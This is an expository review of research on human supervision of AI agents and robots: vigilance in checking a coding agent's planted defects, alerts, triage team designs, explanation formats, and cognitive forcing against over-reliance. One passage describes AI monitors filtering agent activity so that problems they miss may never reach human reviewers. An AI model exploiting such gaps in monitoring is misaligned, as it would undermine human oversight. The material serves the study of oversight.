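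Students dealt with the most boxes when they devised the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry out the actions. They performed worse when they and the computer generated options together, possibly because weighing the computer's suggestions was extra work. Students let the most boxes reach the centre when they did everything manually, so giving people all the work doesn't solve the problem either.

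*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 paper by the same researchers on what seems to be the same experiment, reports that automating implementation helped most while the system worked but made people slower to recover when it failed. A designer therefore has to decide how much everyday performance to give up for faster recovery from a rare failure. For a robot that carries victims out of buildings, the answer depends on how often the robot breaks down and how long a victim can wait for the firefighter to take the controls.

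### Checking a coding agent

Supervisors of AI agents often judge finished work instead of watching a continuous process. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 people who knew at least basic Python judged a coding agent's work. Each person completed six short programming tasks with the agent while smart glasses tracked their gaze, a watch recorded their pulse and breathing, and the software logged their actions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which failed an automatic check and came with a comment identifying it. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that passed the check. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

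Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects that had an outcome. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers resolved 57% and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The vigilance studies likewise found that knowledge of the subject helped but familiarity with the machine did not.

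Inattention did not cause every miss. Some participants ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it. An interface that only directed people's attention back to the code would not prevent those mistakes.

Gaze was an unreliable sign of careful oversight. People who found a defect made fewer eye fixations per minute on average than people who missed one, but the pattern reversed among the 16 participants who found one silent defect and missed the other. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the outcomes. Time spent on the task was a much better indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, and they spent a larger share of the longer period not typing. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the fault, so long reviews are weaker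 evidence of vigilance than these figures suggest.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether review times fail to rise as the agent's work gets more complex. It also suggests rotating people between tasks and training them to notice when their attention flags. Results from Dissanayake and colleagues could inform that training. People's confidence was almost unrelated to whether they had missed a defect, but they rated their checking as more thorough on tasks where they caught one than on tasks where they didn't (4.14 out of 5, against 3.49). The ratings were informative when compared with the same person's usual level, but not when compared between people. Asking supervisors whether they checked this decision as carefully as the last few may therefore work better than asking how sure they are.

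In interviews before the experiment, 12 regular users of AI described something close to the payoff account. They checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some checked less on purpose, while others realised they were doing so only when something went wrong.

### Alerts

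Supervisors do not need to watch constantly for faults that trigger an alert. In the coding experiment, the failed check served as an alert, and participants readily recognised the defects it exposed. They did much worse on defects that triggered no alert.

People can also come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed at Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set for take-off, killing all but one of the people on board. Kaber and Endsley recount that the crew relied on an automatic system to warn them of this mistake. The system failed, and nobody checked the settings by hand.

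Even a good alert produces many false alarms if the agent rarely errs. Suppose an agent gets 20 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and the alert goes off for 90% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. The alert will flag 18 wrong decisions and 98 right ones, so about five in six alerts are false. Supervisors who learn this may reasonably start to ignore the alerts. An alert also has to leave supervisors time to act. Drivers can take around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car, and up to 40 to stabilise it completely. A firefighter who doesn't know which room the robot is in when an alert goes off may need at least as long.

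### Planted failures

If attention depends on how often checking finds an error, designers can plant known errors among the agent's decisions and tell supervisors afterwards which ones they missed. The coding experiment did something similar by showing participants the results of their first three tasks before they started the other three. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. Every participant got this feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice.

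Any increase in vigilance after a failure may be brief. In the coding experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 observations came from only six people, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for how hard each task was. Overall, participants caught roughly 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure in that round came before or after the defect. This is weak evidence against a lasting effect, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure.

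If the effect does fade after a single correct task, planted errors would have to be frequent. Adding 80 planted errors to 1,000 decisions by an agent that errs 2% of the time raises the error rate the supervisor encounters to about 9%. Baddeley and Colquhoun's results suggest that the supervisor would then catch more real errors but also reject more of the agent's good decisions. During a rescue, planted errors would also take up time needed to help real victims, so a fire brigade would probably have to confine them to exercises.

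### Required responses

Trains and some cars require the driver to press or touch something at intervals to show they are awake. Jenkins's 1958 experiment included a similar task. Participants watched a clock-like device for double steps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. When they worked without breaks, they detected fewer double steps over time and responded to the light more slowly. Having to respond to the light did not prevent the decline, but it is unclear whether it slowed the decline, because the experiment had no comparison group without the light task.

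The responses were more useful as a measurement, because people were best at detecting double steps and avoiding false reports when they were answering the lights quickly. An interface could offer a break or bring in a second supervisor when responses slow.

A required response shows that the supervisor is present, but not that they have evaluated anything. Everyone in the coding experiment had to get a passing check before handing over their work, and most silent defects still got through. One interviewed user said that even a long exchange with an AI could be mindless if it consisted of replies like "yes" and "no". A request for approval after every action has the same weakness. Doing part of the job, as people did at the better-performing levels of automation in Kaber and Endsley's experiment, demands more of supervisors but is harder to do absent-mindedly.

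### Several robots at once

Brigades and armies want one person to supervise many robots, which gives that person more competing tasks. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which people worked with 4, 8 or 12 robots in a simulated search and rescue mission. People who only directed the robots' exploration, or only searched the screen for victims, achieved more as the number of robots grew. People who did both tasks did worse with 12 robots than with 8. Workload rose with the number of robots in every condition.

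Wang's results suggest letting the robots explore by themselves so that the person can look for victims. But a supervisor who has not chosen the routes may know little about where each robot is or why it went there, and needs that knowledge when a robot gets into trouble. The limit of 8 to 12 robots is also specific to that task and interface. It is a poor guide to how many morally difficult decisions a person can handle, since even two robots that need decisions about victims at the same moment may be too many.

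Companies that develop AI now run far more than a dozen agents per person, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. This filtering may help reviewers stay attentive, because real problems should be more common among the cases they see than in agent activity as a whole. But problems that the AI monitors miss may never reach a person. The paper calls for companies to measure how reliably their human reviewers catch problems, and says that nobody has yet published such a test.

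## Medical triage under three divisions of labour

Van der Waa and colleagues studied supervision in moral decisions directly. They asked health professionals to work with an agent in a simulated pandemic and decide which patients would get a hospital bed. The professionals did the task under three divisions of labour. The researchers wanted to know how much control the professionals felt they had over the team's decisions, and whether the agent's explanations helped.

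Researchers call such an arrangement a *team design pattern*. It sets out which tasks the person and the agent each do, who can change that assignment, and what they tell each other. The pattern doesn't depend on the task, so a designer could try the same one in a hospital and a fire brigade.

### The patients and the three designs

Each patient goes to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The expert can see the patient's age, profession, family situation, general fitness and severity of symptoms. Beds are scarce, and the researchers arranged the order of arrival so that patients would compete for the last bed. Patients get worse while they wait, so taking longer over one patient can harm the next.

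In the *advice design*, the agent recommends a placement and shows the patient's chance of survival under each option, but the expert makes every decision. The researchers had asked ten people without medical expertise to place each patient as if beds were unlimited. The agent recommends their most common choice, or the next most common if no bed of that kind is free.

In the *allocation design*, the expert first answers questions about whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect a patient's priority. The agent then divides the waiting patients between itself and the expert, who can change the division at any time. The two triage their own patients in parallel.

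In the *autonomous design*, the agent uses the same answers to decide on every patient, pausing for a fixed time before each decision. The expert can watch and ask for explanations but can't overrule its decisions. The paper calls this "supervised autonomy", but by the definitions used earlier, the expert is off the loop while the agent works. The design is closer to "boxed" autonomy, because the expert sets the limits in advance.

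| Design | What the expert sees | When the expert can act | When the action takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Patient details, survival chances and a recommended placement | At every decision | At once |
| Allocation | Who will decide on each patient, and what the agent intends to do | Until the agent has placed the patient | At once |
| Autonomous | The agent's decisions as it makes them | Before the run, by answering questions about values | Later, when the agent applies the answers |

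In the allocation and autonomous designs, the agent gives each patient a score. Severe symptoms count for 3 points, average symptoms for 2 and mild symptoms for 1. Each of the expert's four answers then adds or subtracts 0.25, or leaves the score unchanged if the expert wanted no priority. A patient with 2.5 or more goes to intensive care, one with at least 1.5 goes to the ward, and anyone below that goes home.

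Suppose an expert gives priority to people under 60, medical staff, women and parents. A severely ill, childless man of 70 who has never worked in medicine scores 3 − 1 = 2 and goes to the ward. A 40-year-old female doctor with children and average symptoms scores 2 + 1 = 3 and goes to intensive care. The expert's four answers about social characteristics have outweighed a full grade of severity, a result the expert could easily fail to foresee when filling in the questionnaire.

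The allocation agent hands two patients to the expert when they have the same score and only one bed is left. In the same situation, the autonomous agent gives the bed to whichever patient comes first. Treating only ties as moral decisions is narrow. The man of 70 is not tied with anyone, so the allocation agent would keep his case and send him to the ward unless the expert noticed and took it back.

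### Three types of explanation

The agent could explain itself in three ways. A *confidence explanation* shows the expert how likely the agent is to be right, for instance by giving the number of similar past cases it got right. *Feature contributions* show which patient characteristics counted for or against a placement. A *contrastive explanation* gives the agent's reason for choosing one option instead of another.

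Confidence explanations are meant to help experts judge whether to follow the advice. Feature contributions can expose a bias, for example if marital status affected the advice although the guidelines forbid it. They are quick to read, but they don't show why a characteristic mattered, and people interpret them differently.

A contrastive explanation is most useful when the expert is about to reject the agent's advice, because it can point out something the expert has overlooked. To give one, the agent has to identify which alternative the expert has in mind. This is easy if the expert has just chosen the ward when the agent advised intensive care, but hard if the expert only asks "why?".

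The advice design used all three types of explanation. In the allocation design, contrastive explanations explained why the agent had kept a patient or passed one on, and feature contributions explained what it intended to do with its own patients. The autonomous design relied on feature contributions because the expert had little time to read.

### What the health professionals reported

Seven health professionals took part in sessions of about two hours in November 2020. Four had experience of triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. They triaged 16 patients alone, then 16 more under each design, except for one person who missed the allocation design because of a technical fault. The study was exploratory and qualitative. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and filled in questionnaires that served mainly to prompt questions in interviews.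 On average, they rated the realism of the scenario at 76 out of 100.

Van der Waa and colleagues propose three measures of meaningful human control: felt control, compliance with guidelines and compliance with personal values. This experiment explored only felt control. By their account, a person need not be in the loop as long as the team's behaviour fits the guidelines and the person's values, and the person feels that their earlier instructions gave them control. The autonomous design could therefore count as meaningful human control in principle.

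When the agent gave advice, the experts felt they had adequate control and strong responsibility for the patients, though they found the work strenuous. They took advice that matched their own opinion as confirmation, and many took advice that didn't match as a sign that they should change their decision. The advice came from the ten non-experts, so professionals who felt in control were deferring to people who knew less than they did. The experts assumed that the agent represented what doctors generally decide, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best".

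This is a serious risk if the advice is biased. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021) tested the advice design in pandemic triage with either a biased or an unbiased agent, and found that participants were not resilient to the bias. *Just Following AI Orders* reports an experiment in which clinicians and non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their choices showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged a description of the case, their choices remained unbiased.

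For triage, those results suggest showing the survival chances but not the recommended placement. The experts would probably have accepted this, because five of them missed having the survival statistics when the allocation design left them out. Survival estimates can be biased too, but the expert would still have to decide what to do with them.

The allocation design was meant to reduce the experts' work, and they found it faster. But five had trouble keeping an overview. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because the agent might take the last intensive-care bed while they were considering another patient for it. Others relied on the agent because they had seen it follow the values they had given it. Everyone who used this design valued being able to overrule the allocation. On average, they felt slightly less responsible for the patients than with advice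 (4.16 out of 5, compared with 4.58).

The experts were uncomfortable with the autonomous design, mainly because they could not overrule the agent. They felt least responsible for the patients under this design, and several did not feel motivated to supervise. Some noticed that the agent was following their answers, but none felt that those answers gave them control. Understanding the agent did not guarantee agreement with it, since one expert trusted it but disagreed with some of its decisions.

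The paper is inconsistent about how many of the seven experts preferred the advice design. It gives the number as three in one passage and seven in another, and reports that five ranked it first. Six ranked the autonomous design last, and the seventh liked it only if people could overrule the agent.

van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel more in control when they quickly see the effects of what they do. The interviews fit this conclusion, but the autonomous design differed from the others in more than delay. The experts could not intervene, the decisions came faster than they could follow, and they always did this design last. To isolate delay, researchers would need to compare two groups with the same power to intervene, one of which sees the effects later.

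The experts made little use of the explanations in any design, mainly because of time pressure. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said of the autonomous design. Several wanted pictures instead of text. Afterwards all the experts called the explanations useful, which may show only that they liked having them available. When they did ask for an explanation, they usually did so because the agent had disagreed with them.

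People who already trust the agent have little reason to read explanations meant to prevent over-reliance. The researchers suspect this was the case here, and suggest that agents take account of how busy supervisors are and how much they rely on the agent. Given what prompted the experts to ask for explanations, a simpler possibility is to show a short contrastive explanation only when the expert and the agent disagree. This would not help when both make the same mistake.

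### Scoring the decisions themselves

The interviews do not show whether any design led to better triage. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) measured both the decisions and the feeling of control in a similar task. Their 21 participants had no medical training and played a physician. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon have to ration care and were publicly debating whether social factors should count. Each round had 16 patients, three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Participants first worked alone, then used the three designs in random order.

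The agent in the allocation design now handed over more cases to the participant. It passed on patients whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, and alerted the participant when a bed shortage forced it to give someone less care than their score warranted.

The researchers used four main measures:

- *Felt control*: participants rated their overview, the time pressure and how well care was distributed, and also how content they were with four randomly chosen decisions.
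- *Compliance with guidelines*: an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience had judged in advance which placements would be acceptable for each patient.
- *Compliance with personal values*: each decision scored +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it fitted what the participant had said about age, gender, marital status and profession.
- *Survival*: a simplified health model determined how many patients were alive one simulated day later.

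People's sense of control and their contentment with the decisions did not differ significantly between the designs. But compliance with the guidelines was highest in the allocation design, followed by the advice design. It was lowest when people worked alone, though the autonomous agent did not comply significantly better. More patients survived in the advice and allocation designs than when the person or the agent decided alone.

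According to the paper's abstract, participants could exercise more control when the agent advised them or shared the work. This was true of their compliance with guidelines, which the authors call normative control, but not of how much control they felt. The questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement in their decisions.

Overall, only 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines, partly because there were often too few beds to give patients the care the guidelines called for. The nurse also judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free, so saving a bed could count as an error.

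The error model requires a comparison with an unsupervised agent, which the autonomous condition provides. This condition is most directly comparable to the allocation design, because the agent used the same scoring rule in both. People and the agent did better together than either did alone, which suggests that participants corrected or avoided more bad decisions than they introduced. Triaging in parallel may also have helped, because patients waited less. The advantage over people working alone could be partly due to practice, because every participant worked alone first.

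The agent's rule may have made supervision look more valuable than it would be with a better agent. In this version, a patient needed a score of at least 3 for intensive care, and severe symptoms alone gave exactly 3. If a participant wanted no social characteristic to count, the agent in that case applied the guidelines' own preference for younger patients. It therefore subtracted 0.1 from the score of a 70-year-old librarian with severe symptoms and average fitness, and sent the librarian to the ward even if all three intensive-care beds were empty. A supervisor could easily correct that decision, but a simple change to the rule would also have prevented it.

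The measure of personal values failed. On a scale from −1 to 1, average scores in the four conditions ranged from −0.22 to 0.12 and were not distinguishable from zero overall. The researchers think their questions were too abstract to reveal what people valued. The autonomous agent scored no higher, even though its rule included the participant's own answers. Each answer could change a patient's score by at most 0.2, so the agent hardly acted on those values. We can therefore conclude little from this measure about whether people's values guide their triage.

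Participants reported a lower *moral load* in the autonomous design than in any other condition. Moral load combined how responsible they felt with how reluctant or uncomfortable they were about their choices. Like the professionals, they seem to have felt less involved in decisions that the agent made for them. Supervisors may welcome a lower moral load, but the autonomous design also led to worse outcomes than the advice and allocation designs.

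The professionals reported losing control in the autonomous design, but the lay participants' ratings showed no significant difference. The questionnaire may explain this discrepancy, since none of its four statements covered whether people could influence the agent. Van den Bosch and colleagues concede that someone with no control might still approve of how the care was distributed. The professionals talked at length about being unable to overrule the agent, so the interviews are probably better evidence about control, despite the smaller sample.

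### Explaining consequences that come late

If people feel less control when their instructions take effect later, the agent could tell them in advance what those instructions will lead to. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. Zhang (2022) tried it in a simulated search and rescue mission, in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology titled *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*.

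Each of the 34 participants played the leader of a rescue team. The participants ranked characteristics of victims, such as age and vital signs, by how much each should affect who was rescued first. A robot then followed this ranking through three rounds of rescues while the leader watched, unable to overrule it or change the ranking. This arrangement resembles the autonomous triage design.

Half the participants also saw two-part explanations, a combination Zhang chose after consulting a firefighter. The *consequential* part named the victim the robot would rescue next and the characteristic that decided this choice. The *counterfactual* part named the victim the robot would have chosen if the leader had set different priorities.

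Zhang measured situation awareness by stopping the simulation after each round and asking questions. After the first round, people were asked what was happening; after the second, what it meant; and after the third, what would happen next. People who saw explanations were better at predicting what would happen next, averaging 40 out of 100 compared with 26 for the others. Their overall awareness was also higher, at 41 compared with 30. But they felt no more in control, averaging 3.10 out of 5 compared with 3.12 for the others.

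One reading is that people can understand what a machine will do and still feel unable to affect it. Six participants complained that they had too small a role in the task. One said they could only observe the robot and not override its choice of victim. Zhang also suggests that some people missed parts of the explanations under time pressure, as the health professionals had.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The averages and spreads that Zhang reports give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.45 to +0.41 points for the explanations' effect on felt control. Across all participants, felt control was 0.17 points higher for every ten additional points on the prediction questions. If better prediction caused that difference, the explanations should have raised felt control by about 0.23 points, which is well inside the interval.

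The correlation may have another cause. People who often played computer games felt more in control than those who seldom played (3.44 compared with 2.96), perhaps because they found it easier to follow several things at once. Someone with that skill might predict the robot's actions better and also feel more comfortable supervising it, even if neither led to the other.

Zhang's explanations may be more useful for revising instructions than for making people feel in control. About three quarters of the participants who saw the explanations agreed that they would help them set priorities next time. In the triage example, a counterfactual explanation could have shown the expert that the 70-year-old man would get an intensive-care bed if age and profession did not count. The expert could then have changed the answers before the agent dealt with any real patients. Zhang's participants set their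 priorities only once, so the experiment did not test whether the explanations would have led them to set better ones.

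## How the form of a robot's explanations affects its supervisors

In 2024, five bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology used a simulated firefighting robot to test whether the way it explains itself changes how people supervise it. The robot hands over decisions whose predicted moral sensitivity exceeds a threshold, and its standard message includes a bar chart of feature contributions to that prediction, such as those of the temperature and the number of victims. Each student changed one thing about these messages:

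- Pietroianu (2024), in *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, replaced the chart with text that gave the same information.
- Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, shortened the message and simplified the chart each time the same kind of decision came up again.
- Pandeva (2024), in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, had the robot state general rules about when it hands decisions over.
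- Negrilă (2024), in *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, hid the chart until the supervisor asked for it.
- Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, added a contrastive explanation, which showed how the situation would have to differ for the robot to allocate the decision the other way.

These small student projects each compared 20 people who saw the new version with 20 who saw the standard one, and most participants were under 25. Afterwards, participants rated their *capacity trust* (whether the robot seemed reliable and capable), their *moral trust* (whether it seemed ethical and sincere) and their satisfaction with the explanations. The software recorded the *disagreement rate*, the number of times a supervisor changed who would decide divided by the number of decisions the robot allocated.

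| Thesis | New version | People (new, standard) | Capacity trust out of 7 (new, standard) | Disagreement rate (new, standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pietroianu | Text instead of a chart | 20, 20 | 5.89, 5.37; no test | 8%, 6%; no test |
| Ibanez | More abstract over time | 20, 20 | 5.53, 5.38; p = 0.68 | 2.9%, 6%; p = 0.25 |
| Pandeva | General rules | 20, 20 | No significant difference; p = 0.42 | No significant difference; p = 0.33 |
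| Negrilă | Chart on demand | 20, 20 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Wu | Contrastive explanation added | 20, 20 | 5.82, 5.38; p = 0.029 | 1.6%, 6%; p = 0.092 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the new version had no effect.

### Text or a bar chart

Pietroianu concludes that text can improve supervision, partly because people who read text intervened more often. They averaged 1.10 interventions each, compared with 0.80 for people who saw charts. These averages work out to 22 interventions with text and 16 with charts, a difference that two people intervening three times each could account for. The median was 0 in both groups, so more than half the people in each never intervened.

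The thesis reports no significance test for this result, but it does give the standard deviations, which were 1.37 with text and 1.17 with charts. The standard error of the difference is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.37^2 + 1.17^2}{20}} \approx 0.40$$

The difference of 0.30 is about three quarters of a standard error. If the format made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 46% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 fewer interventions with text to 1.1 more. This calculation is rough because the data are small counts with many zeros, but it shows that the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of format. A study would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

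Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap in capacity trust, since a t-test based on the reported averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the groups differed before anyone met the robot. Fourteen of the 20 people who read text had a university degree, compared with three of the 20 who saw charts. The text group was also more inclined to trust technology in general, so its members might have trusted this robot whichever format it used. Pietroianu acknowledges both differences and says there was no time for an analysis that might have adjusted for them.

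### A shared comparison group

Pietroianu collected the chart data first because other studies were going to use them. The published figures strongly suggest that at least two of the other theses used them. Wu's standard group has the same averages as Pietroianu's chart group for disagreement rate, moral trust, satisfaction, risk-taking, trust in technology and utilitarian beliefs. The standard deviations differ slightly, by about as much as they would if one student had divided by 20 and the other by 19 when calculating them.

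Ibanez's standard group matches too, except that its average moral trust is 5.32 instead of 5.05. Even this difference suggests that the two groups are the same 20 people, because the lowest moral trust score in Pietroianu's chart group was 0, and removing one 0 from 20 scores that average 5.05 raises the average to 5.32. Participants could answer "does not fit" to any item, so the 0 may belong to someone who gave that answer to all the moral items and should have had no score. Without it, the gap in moral trust between text and charts shrinks from 0.68 to about 0.41. This one score also accounts for part of the wide spread of moral trust scores among people who saw charts, which Pietroianu took as a sign that charts produce mixed reactions.

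Pandeva's standard group has the same mix of men and women and the same distribution of gaming experience, although the education figures differ by one person. Negrilă's standard group may well be the same one too. If so, the five theses involved about 120 people instead of 200.

Their results are therefore not independent. Capacity trust was higher with text, with increasingly abstract messages and with contrastive explanations than in the standard group. These three differences could mean that the standard messages can be improved, or that one group of 20 people happened to give low ratings. Similarly, a few unusually assertive people in that group could explain why Ibanez and Wu both found less disagreement with their new versions. Both say they assigned participants at random, which is hard to reconcile with reusing a group that had already taken part.

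### Abstract, general, on-demand and contrastive messages

The lack of significant differences is also weak evidence that the form of an explanation doesn't matter, partly because participants may barely have seen some of the changes. Ibanez's robot first explained a decision about tactics in several sentences. After the same kind of decision had come up six times, it asked little more than whether to continue or switch. Judging from the intervention figures, a supervisor saw only about 13 allocations in a session, spread over four kinds of decision. Each kind therefore came up about three times on average, and many people may never have seen the shortest messages. The robot also shortened its explanations according to how often a kind of decision had come up, without checking whether the supervisor had understood the earlier ones.

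Pandeva produced general rules by running the robot's formulas on every combination of values and counting how often the predicted sensitivity exceeded the threshold. Under one rule, when the victim is close to the fire source and the temperature is above the safety limit, the sensitivity is below the threshold in 76.92% of cases. The percentages in these rules are shares of possible combinations, not of situations that arise in real fires. Some rules were also confusing. In one message, the robot asked the supervisor to decide because the sensitivity was above the threshold, then said that this happens in 30.77% of such cases. A supervisor could reasonably wonder why the robot cited a rule under which it would usually make the decision itself.

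Negrilă found that how often people pressed the "Extra info" button was barely correlated with their trust in the robot and didn't depend on their backgrounds. Hiding the chart had no detectable downside, which is useful to know if supervisors are short of time, as the health professionals in the triage experiment were.

Wu's robot searched for the smallest change in the situation that would move the predicted sensitivity to the other side of the threshold, then showed the changed values. The rise in capacity trust is the only significant effect reported in any of the five theses, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The reported statistics fit a one-sided test for paired measurements, although the two groups were different people. An ordinary two-sided t-test on the reported averages gives a p-value of about 0.06. Satisfaction with the explanations fell from 3.89 to 3.59 out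 of 5, also with a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. Wu tested only whether satisfaction had risen, so the thesis reports a p-value of 0.97 for the fall. The evidence that contrastive explanations increased trust in the robot is therefore about as strong as the evidence that they lowered satisfaction.

### Why more interventions may not mean better supervision

Pietroianu treats the higher disagreement rate under text explanations as a sign of active supervision, while Wu suggests that the lower rate under contrastive explanations may reflect better understanding. Either reading could be right, but if both a rise and a fall can count as an improvement, we can't judge from the rate alone whether supervision improved.

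Suppose the robot keeps eight decisions for itself, and experienced firefighters think two of them are too sensitive for it. A supervisor who takes over only those two has supervised perfectly with two interventions. A supervisor who instead takes over four of the other six has intervened twice as often and missed both sensitive decisions.

To tell these supervisors apart, researchers would have to record three things:

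- which decisions independent experts think the robot should keep and which it should hand over;
- what the robot would have chosen, and what the supervisor chose instead;
- what happened to the victims and firefighters as a result.

The expert judgments would make it possible to count hits and false alarms. Comparing the two choices would show whether taking over a decision changed anything. The software did log the share of victims rescued, but Pietroianu says the task was designed with full completion in mind, so this measure left little room for differences.

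The robot would also have to make mistakes. Ibanez and Pandeva both suggest that people trusted it mainly because it behaved reliably. If it was right nearly every time, people were correct to intervene seldom, and no form of explanation could have helped them catch errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes a similar point. It adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. People who accept everything from an accurate system will perform well without that ability.

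### Making people think before they see advice

Experiments on AI advice often include deliberate errors to measure over-reliance directly. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the proposed remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help people understand the AI system and how reliable it is. The Delft students' explanations are mostly of the second kind.

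*Cognitive forcing* belongs to the first and interrupts a quick, habitual judgment so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three interfaces that did not show an AI's suggestion immediately, with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with its stated confidence. Others had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Another group worked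 without AI.

When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The experiment didn't detect a difference between the three versions of forcing.

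Across all meals, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, so the benefit disappeared. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt when the AI was right, and the averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. In terms of the error model, people corrected more of the AI's wrong suggestions but also replaced more of its right ones with wrong answers.

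In this experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, but not significantly more likely to follow its right ones. Participants also tended to do worst when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked best. In the Delft results, higher trust in the firefighting robot or satisfaction with it could therefore accompany worse supervision.

The effect of cognitive forcing also depends on the person and the setting. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, it helped everyone identify the ingredient when the AI was wrong. But when the researchers also counted whether people chose the best replacement, only those who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.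 The methods were particularly ineffective for people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

A delay also does more harm in a fire than when someone is looking at a picture of a meal. Making a supervisor wait 30 seconds at each of 13 decisions would add up to six and a half minutes. A brigade could reduce the lost time by delaying only decisions where a wrong choice might kill someone, but the robot would have to recognise those decisions.

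### The cost of checking an explanation

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. In the notation of the error model, where $e$ is the agent's error rate and $h$ is the chance that a check leads to a correction, a rough version of their idea is that checking pays when

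$$e\,h\,L > C$$

Here $L$ is what the person gains by correcting an error, and $C$ is the time or effort that checking takes. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes $C$ small enough, or $h$ large enough, for people to start checking. If reading the explanation takes as long as solving the problem, they have no more reason to check than before.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

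In the first experiment, the highlighted route made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The researchers had predicted a benefit in medium mazes too, so their theory was more accurate about the direction of the effect than about how large a maze had to be for it to appear. In further experiments, over-reliance fell when explanations were easier to check and when people earned more for correct answers. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

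One of the harder explanations was a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which people had to trace through the maze themselves. Here text was more work to check than a picture, although Pietroianu's participants rated text higher. The two results are compatible because the explanations serve different purposes. A highlighted route lets people test whether the answer is right. In a rescue decision, a chart or paragraph about feature contributions only shows how the robot arrived at a predicted sensitivity above its threshold. The supervisor can compare the temperature with the reading on the screen, but still has to judge whether the robot weighted it correctly and whether to send a firefighter in.

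*AI Watchdog* mentions a related finding that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when shown part of its solution than when shown no explanation, and least when shown the complete solution. A complete solution takes longer to read but gives people more to test.

The AI was wrong in 20% of the mazes. If it had been wrong in only 2%, a check would have needed to take a tenth of the effort, or a correction to be worth ten times as much, for checking to be equally worthwhile.

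Recent results suggest that plain-language explanations often make people more willing to accept advice without helping them reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

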